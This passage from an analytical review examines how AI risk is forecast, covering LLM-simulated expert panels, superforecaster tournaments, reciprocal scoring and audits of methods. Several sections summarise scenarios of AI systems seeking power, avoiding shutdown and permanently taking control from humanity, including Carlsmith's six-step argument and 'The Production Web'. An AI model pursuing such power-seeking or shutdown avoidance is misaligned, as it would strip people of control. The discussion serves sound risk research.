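A panel like this takes weeks or months, and the nine models contain thousands of values to estimate, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five personas: a network defence specialist, an engineer who takes malicious software apart, an AI security researcher, an analyst of hacking groups and a compliance officer. Each persona had a background and a bias, such as "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". The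 personas answered in a single round, because further rounds had not noticeably improved the estimates in a trial.

One cybersecurity expert then read all the values and looked for implausible ones. The companion paper gives some evidence that such a reviewer can spot mistakes. Murray and colleagues sent one expert twelve baseline probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and their explanations, and the expert objected to all three. The test is good but small, and a planted error is easier to notice than a figure that is plausible but wrong.

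Both humans and personas estimated the ransomware model, so their answers can be compared directly. The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its factors, so these gaps compounded, and the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

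Oddly, the personas estimated that, for some factors, a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one. In two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. The personas said AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. However, part of the fall came from using the mean. The baseline ranges had long tails of very high values, and the personas often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

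### How well simulated panels do

The most detailed test of the idea so far produced more favourable results. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play every participant in a Delphi study, including the mediator who summarises the answers between rounds. Mario Fritz also co-wrote the cyberattack paper, so the test is not fully independent.

The researchers began with questions that have known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked five personas to estimate it from the other systems' results. On three benchmarks, estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the other systems' average would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models'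 training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those results.

These results are impressive, but the questions are easier than those in the cyberattack models. The personas could see how similar systems had performed, whereas nobody has data on nearly identical cases for estimating how many gangs will attack hospitals once AI improves. The personas also relied heavily on knowing which system was which. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The personas were less reliable about their own uncertainty, with the true value falling within their plausible range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

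In an earlier study by Murray's group, two panels of experts estimated the chance that criminals could develop a piece of malware with help from AI systems of different strengths. The simulated GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of one human panel on average. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so the simulated panel must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. Because the human panels disagreed this much, the simulated panel's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

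Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their own simulated panels, which tracked the human medians well on probabilities but again diverged on counts. On a third subject, the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise, both models gave about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. Models from two different companies can thus agree with each other while differing greatly from specialists, though nobody yet knows which figure is closer.

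### Are five personas five judges?

One reason to count the personas separately is that each approaches the problem from a different angle. A defender persona may mention an alarm that a hacking-group analyst persona would leave out. Asking a model several times and averaging its answers also removes some of their randomness.

The evidence suggests that most of the variety in estimates comes from the choice of model and that the persona makes little difference. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between personas of the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same persona. After the personas had seen a summary of the group's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

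A separate test on the malware questions replaced all five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas. This hardly changed the combined estimates, which moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

An exact formula shows how little averaging can achieve when estimates are so close together:

squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the estimates

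Suppose five personas typically differ by 2.4 points and each is about 10 points from the truth. Averaging them reduces the error only to about 9.8 points. If they differ by 0.5 points, the improvement is too small to matter. Averaging five independent judges with errors of 10 points would reduce the error to about 4.5 points.

Averaging cannot remove an error that nearly all the forecasters share, as happened with one question in the ransomware study. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The personas had to estimate how AI would change the size of a payment. In both simulated panels, four of the five personas started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000 and so the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the misunderstanding because they had human answers for comparison. Once they reworded the question,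 the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

Human experts share errors too, and a panel of nine volunteers is a small sample, as the disagreement between the two malware panels suggests. The nine cybersecurity experts saw the same baseline figures and probably read many of the same industry reports, so they didn't provide nine independent judgements either. But they have had different jobs and seen different attacks, whereas five personas draw on one set of training data.

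When it comes to cancelling errors, five personas of one model are much closer to one judge than to five. That judge may still be good, and it could answer thousands of questions that no human panel would have time for. An accurate description of the result would be "an estimate from one language model, averaged over five prompts". Using several companies' models would add more variety than writing more personas, although the sea-level example suggests that those models can share errors too. Lorenz and Fritz themselves recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by disagreement between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

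Only outcomes can show how accurate these panels are. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. They also identify a prediction that could be checked in the real world: once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data, enough for security companies to notice. To be resolvable, the prediction still needs a threshold, a date and a source for the count.

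## What happened when AI risk was put to scored forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helps to run, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. The institute asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions about threats to humanity. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.

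### Four months of forecasting

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the set-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier authors had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the end of humanity. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. Participants estimated the chance of such outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

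Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, where they could discuss their forecasts and revise them. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, more than five million words in all, and prizes went to good explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

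The table gives the median estimates for AI. The experts here are the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered, not all 80.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger points to this result as evidence against one possible explanation, that experts exaggerate every small risk. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters could start from a past rate, and they agreed.

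The two groups also came fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The groups differed most about what AI would do to the world once it existed. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%.

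After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who held both superforecaster medians could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. That fits badly with a median date of 2060 for advanced AI. The mismatch doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, since the definitions differ and each median may come from a different person, but it does mean that a set of medians can't be treated as one coherent view of the future.

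### Who took part, and how the question was put

The expert figure depends on which experts agreed to take part. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median of a few dozen specialists willing to spend months on questions about existential risk, and other AI specialists might have given quite different answers.

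The answer format also affected estimates. In a parallel survey of the public, the institute found that people gave estimates about a million times lower when they had to answer in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. Replying to comments, a member of the institute's staff said the team had not expected so large an effect, but thought it would be smaller among tournament participants because they either had settled views or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the participants. One reader also suspected that the very unlikely examples shown with the odds question lowered the estimates more than the odds format did. Karger cautioned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

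### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The organisers could score the short-term questions against actual outcomes, but the outcomes of questions running to 2100 would come too late for awarding prizes. For questions about the years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed splitting people with good forecasting records into separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

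The method doesn't directly reward accuracy, so it needs an argument for why forecasters would aim for the truth. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these agreements is stable, because whoever departs from it loses the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the serious work, and believes that serious work leads to the same answer, the others can win only by doing it too. Accuracy then becomes what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the "Schelling point", the answer people converge on when they can't coordinate.

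Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster cares about the truth with strength α and about a prize for matching the others with strength π. If she loses satisfaction with the squared distance from each, her best answer is:

answer = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × the average she expects from others) ÷ (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone receives unbiased evidence. A forecaster's best guess at the others' average is then her own estimate, and under the formula, her best answer is to report it honestly. Suppose instead that she puts a risk at 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best answer is then (10 + 4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 3.6%. If she cares nine times as much, it falls to 2.8%. A bigger prize encourages more effort, but it also gives people a stronger reason to repeat what they believe is everyone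 else's mistake.

Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters are well calibrated, so there is little reason to expect bias from them. This is a good answer for forecasts of next year's elections, but it is weak for forecasts of extinction because nobody has a track record of making them.

They discuss three further objections. First, forecasters may ignore private information that the other group lacks. But if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it still has to convince enough teammates to move the median. Second, forecasters may be lazy, which organisers can discourage by choosing people who value their reputations and requiring them to explain their forecasts. Third, friends on opposite teams may agree on answers in advance, which anonymity makes harder.

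The main evidence for the method comes from an experiment with 1,284 people in June 2021. They forecast ten outcomes that would be known on 30 June, such as oil prices and Covid cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes awarded at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the accuracy group scored −0.53, the matching group −0.52 and the random-prize group −0.34. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

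People can therefore be paid to predict each other's forecasts without losing much accuracy, at least when the answer is under four weeks away. Over such a short period, anyone guessing what superforecasters will say about the oil price can start from today's price. Forecasts about AI in 2100 have no such common starting point. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock present reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring and acknowledge that the gains in information may extend only one to five years ahead.

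The 2022 tournament avoided one of these problems. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on the second answer, so participants didn't have to adjust their own forecasts to win, but nothing directly rewarded them for making those forecasts accurate.

People with high reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, though that top fifth was five people. Hadshar suggests that these lower numbers might deserve more weight if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in general, but also gives a reason for doubt. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters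 scored higher only because they were better at predicting superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so a superforecaster with typical views will predict other superforecasters well for that reason alone.

### The first 38 answers

Three years later, some of the ordinary questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, a small gap that could easily be due to chance.

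The groups tied overall but made opposite errors. Everyone underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
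| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

The experts did better on those four questions, but that is weak evidence that they understood AI better or that their fears deserve more credit. The four results are not independent, because AI improved faster than most people in 2022 expected. Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An average of 24.6% is also still low. And a mathematics test can't settle the two groups' main disagreement, which was about what powerful AI would lead to.

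The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions was related to how worried they were about the long term. Every correlation was close to zero. With so few questions, luck accounts for much of anyone's score, so a real correlation would be hard to detect. For now, neither side can cite its short-term record as a reason to believe its forecast for 2100.

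Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Forecasting skill still made a considerable difference, since an educated member of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

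### One per cent, five per cent and six per cent

Superforecasters have also examined a single argument in detail. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently take control from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment Inc. to have superforecasters review the report and make their own estimates. They first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made final changes in May 2023.

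| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that never seeks power in unintended ways than a flawed one that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
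| The result is that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three claims higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought people were more likely to build dangerous AI, but they thought the damage was much less likely to spread until humanity lost control. The overall estimates of 1% and 5% don't show this difference.

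The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. This doesn't require an arithmetical mistake, because a group's median for the whole argument can differ from the product of its medians for the steps. Splitting an argument into many steps may also lower the resulting probability, if people don't fully accept the earlier steps when they judge the later ones. Good Judgment asked its reviewers about this danger.

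The last claim is a matter of values, so no forecasting record helps to decide it. People who agree about everything that would happen can still disagree about whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had given this claim Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, the product of their probabilities would have risen from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

In the same project, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This is compatible with their 1% estimate, which runs only to 2070 and does not assume that AGI arrives. They thought AGI was only 40% likely to arrive by 2070, so worlds in which it does contribute 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%, to the total risk by 2200. That total is therefore at least 2.4%, compared with 1% by 2070.

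The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that people could build the AI in Carlsmith's first claim by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap. Carlsmith also found the superforecasters' written arguments mostly unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on distant questions, so Carlsmith's own estimates did not move far towards theirs.

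### Why arguing did not bring the two sides together

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the 2022 tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, despite prizes for persuasive arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

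Several participants have offered more mundane explanations for the failure to converge. They discussed the questions in written comment threads with a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh, and another wrote that their group barely argued at all. If these explanations are right, the failure to converge is weak evidence of how people respond to good arguments, because many participants never properly encountered them.

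*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the discussions for their changes.

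Lack of engagement therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The two groups also agreed about much of the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median for the worried group was 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

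The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe fall in human wellbeing. Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about timing. That may be right, but the list of bad outcomes changed along with the period. The sceptics could think extinction unlikely even in a thousand years and still see a real chance that AI would severely reduce human wellbeing.

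### Looking for questions that would change minds

The participants in the collaboration also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views about 2100. Cruxes connect an untestable forecast with testable ones. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

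Even this crux would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, because the sceptics thought a large change in their views was unlikely. They gave METR about a 1% chance of reaching such a conclusion, which would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Otherwise, their estimate would fall slightly, to about 0.09%.

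McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues searched for such questions more systematically in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each which future events would change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They also asked which events would matter if an earlier one had already happened, so the answers formed a tree. They turned the results into 75 resolvable questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things to its people, such as preventing at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

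Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of each question's value of information, where 100% is the value of learning now whether AI will cause extinction. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting websites.

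The values are low, although the multiple is impressive. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 while governments respond badly, scored 6.3%. The question about losing votes and other rights scored 3.6%, and the best question from the websites scored 0.3%. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, since the websites' users write questions that interest them and don't try to find signs of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that eight raters are few, that they made some estimates very quickly, and that the process took a lot of labour. The scores also depend on how people think they would react to events, which nobody can check until the events occur.

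### The newest estimates

The 2022 tournament captured views at one point in time. Its successor, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years to track how their views change, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth round, panel members updated their forecasts on a first-round question for the first time. The question was about how AI will affect society by 2040.

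In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, although experts usually give the higher figure, and the median member of the public said 35%. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, and their doubt in 2022 was about whether that harm would reach billions of people.

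The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe like the one in the 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time the forecasters had to assume either slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert, AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
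|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Even the estimate for the rapid case is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about progress. This difference may confirm that expert estimates depend heavily on which experts answer. It doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited a different group.

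The figures also do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with face masks in their paper on reciprocal scoring. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths in a world with a mask rule. A forecaster might likewise associate rapid AI progress with weak regulation or an arms race, which would then account for part of the extra risk. To isolate the effect of speed, the institute would have to ask what would happen if the pace of progress changed and everything else initially stayed the same.

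### What 2030 can settle

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, as do most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration. One of the tournament questions is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Readers will be able to compare those answers with dated probabilities and written reasons from both sides, which they can't do for the fourteen "super-forecasts" about cybersecurity. The work has already clarified the disagreement. Most participants on both sides expect powerful AI, but they disagree about how quickly and how severely it will harm people. Months of discussion did not produce agreement, and scoring has not validated either 0.38% or 3% as the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research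 Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts about AI in 2030 turn out to be right.

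## How often the words appear without the methods

No published study appears to have counted how many AI risk papers use forecasting language without resolvable questions, accuracy records or a rule for combining judgements, so any claim that most papers do this, or that few do, is a guess. The closest evidence is Beard and colleagues' 2020 review of numerical claims about catastrophes, which shows how researchers arrived at their numbers but not what they called them.

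### What the 2020 review counted

Of the 66 sources in the review, about 45%, or roughly 30, relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

There were very few sources on AI, however. The review's notes number the sources by hazard, and at most six fall between those on climate change and those on asteroids. They include surveys of experts and a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail with a probability for each branch. Even if all six relied on opinion, that is weak evidence of a general rule. If three in ten AI studies had used something else, a random sample of six would still include none of them about 12% of the time.

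Beard and colleagues also rated each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy. The table gives their ratings for the four methods that rely on judgement.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Extinction in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
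| Plain average of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, extinction in general |
| Average weighted by each judge's reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured methods, such as Delphi studies | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, extinction in general |

No source in the review weighted its judges by past accuracy, with one partial exception. The reviewers mention that Open Philanthropy had commissioned superforecasters to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and choosing people for their accuracy is a kind of weighting, since everyone else gets a weight of zero. The low ratings for weighting are surprising, given how well it worked in IARPA's tournament. The reviewers' reason is that nobody knows how success at short-term questions relates to success at long-term ones.

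Opinion accounted for a high share of the sources, but the other sources were not necessarily better. Two research groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. According to the review, the problem is that researchers often use opinion carelessly. Beard and colleagues say that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of those who gave subjective estimates reported any such training.

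### Why this does not answer the question

The review sorts sources by method, so a survey counts towards the 45% whether it presents its results as opinion or as a forecast. The review also includes only claims with numbers, which excludes the clearest cases of work that is labelled as forecasting but uses no forecasting method. The reviewers mention a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on "predicting future AI failures", which did not qualify because it gave no probability. The fourteen "super-forecasts" about cybersecurity would not have qualified either.

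Parts of the review are also out of date. In 2020 it reported that no superforecaster had tried to predict human extinction and that nobody had used a Delphi study to put numbers on existential risk. Superforecasters made such predictions in the 2022 tournament, and the 272-expert study has since put numbers on catastrophic risks from AI. Weighting by past accuracy still seems rare. Neither study used it for its main results, nor did the cyberattack modellers.

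Three other assessments also find weak methods, though none counts how often forecasting labels are used. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, concluded that none of the estimates of extinction risk then available rested on a rigorous and suitable method. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a later article on neglected catastrophes, reports that estimates of AI catastrophe come mainly from expert surveys. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an informal forum post, found none of the combined forecasts of existential risk reliable. The article on neglected catastrophes relies on two of the surveys in the 2020 review, so these findings are not independent.

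Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He separates two probabilities that authors often run together:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the initial event × chance that the event destroys civilisation

If the chance of an AI-assisted attack on power grids were 10%, and the chance that such an attack would destroy civilisation were 2%, the chance of a catastrophe of this kind would be 0.2%. The first number may be based on past cases, and forecasters can be scored on it, but there are no past cases for the second. A paper could therefore use good forecasting methods for the first number and guesswork for the second, and a count that gave the paper a single grade would hide the difference.

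Baum also argues that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, so a paper without one isn't necessarily defective. He found that methods that produce better results are generally harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting this trade-off but arguing that researchers could easily improve on both counts. They are surely right about two of the three practices discussed here. It takes only a few sentences to put a date on a question and state how the answers were combined, though an accuracy record takes much longer to build.

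Another difficulty is where the work is published. Sarma and colleagues judge that work on when AGI will arrive appears mostly on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, and much less in indexed academic journals. They base this on their knowledge of the field rather than a count. They describe their report as unsystematic and say that a more systematic treatment would be valuable. The report also concerns the timing of AGI more than its dangers. If work on AI risk follows the same pattern, a search of journals would miss much of the best forecasting and many of the loosest guesses.

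### Eleven works compared

The table below compares eleven works to show what forms the mismatch takes. The works were chosen for contrast and include some that follow forecasting practice closely and one that makes no forecast, so the proportions in the table cannot be used to estimate how common the mismatch is in the field.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the dangers described in 86 papers into 13 categories, such as environmental harm and loss of control. Its abstract contains no claim about how likely these dangers are or when they will happen.

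The other is a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. An appendix headed "Forecasting Scenarios" includes "The Production Web", a story in which companies automate one department after another until they trade mainly with each other, too fast for any human to supervise. The story has no date or probability.

Another appendix lists twelve well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the lowest, 0%, and Yampolskiy the highest, 99.9%. Grey and Segerie warn that many of them gave no timeframe and that they meant different things by catastrophe, but still call such estimates important inputs for policy.

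The same chapter describes a real forecasting contest. In 2021, forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. The chapter uses the word "forecast" for both an undated story and a prediction that was checked against the result.

| Work | Word for its own results | Dated questions | Probabilities | Accuracy record | Combining rule |
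|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radanliev and colleagues | Super-forecasts | No | No | No | No |
| Grey and Segerie, "The Production Web" | Forecasting scenario | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Cebrian and colleagues | Forecast, scenario, projection | Partly: values for 2030, but vague assumptions | No | No | Not needed |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario | Yes, as single values | In supporting work | For some authors | None: authors' estimates kept separate |
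| Grace and colleagues | Predictions, forecasts | Partly: clearer for abilities than for harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues | Expert belief | Partly: a date, but some vague outcomes | Yes | No | Mean |
| Murray and colleagues, cyberattack models | Method is "a type of forecasting", results are not a forecast | No | Yes | Not for the panel | Equal weight |
| Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters' forecasts | Partly: a date, but one step is a value judgement | Yes | Yes, on other subjects | Median |
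| The 2022 tournament | Forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes, on short-term questions | Median |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | Forecasts | Yes | Yes | For superforecasters | Median |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | None | No | No | Not needed | Not needed |

In these papers, forecasting language is not a reliable sign of forecasting methods. The 2022 article uses the strongest word in the table but none of the methods, while Saeri and colleagues use several of the methods but avoid the word "forecast".

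Reporting accuracy records is the least common practice. Almost every study that questioned several people explains how it combined their answers, but accuracy records appear mainly in studies where the researchers recruited superforecasters or ran a tournament themselves.

The table also shows how much the number of mismatches depends on the definition. Seven of the eleven works describe their own results as forecasts of some kind. If a mismatch means lacking all three of a dated question, an accuracy record and a combining rule, two of the seven (29%) qualify, the "super-forecasts" and "The Production Web". If it means falling short on any one of the three where it applies, five qualify (71%), or six (86%) if every participant must have an accuracy record.

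### An audit of climate forecasts

Researchers have tried to measure forecasting practice in climate research, and their results give reason for caution about repeating the exercise. In *Global Warming* (2007), Green and Armstrong, two specialists in forecasting methods, audited that year's IPCC report against a checklist of 140 principles. They chose the report after asking 240 experts for the most credible source of long-term temperature forecasts. Of the 42 who gave a reference, 30 named the IPCC.

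They each read the chapter that evaluates climate models, then spent about an hour scoring it from −2 to +2 on each principle. They could also mark a principle as irrelevant, or say that the chapter gave too little information to rate it.

| Result of the audit | Number of principles |
|---|---|
| On the checklist | 140 |
| Relevant to the chapter | 127 |
| Relevant, but too little information to rate | 38 |
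| Rated | 89 |
| Clearly violated | 60 |
| Apparently violated | 12 |

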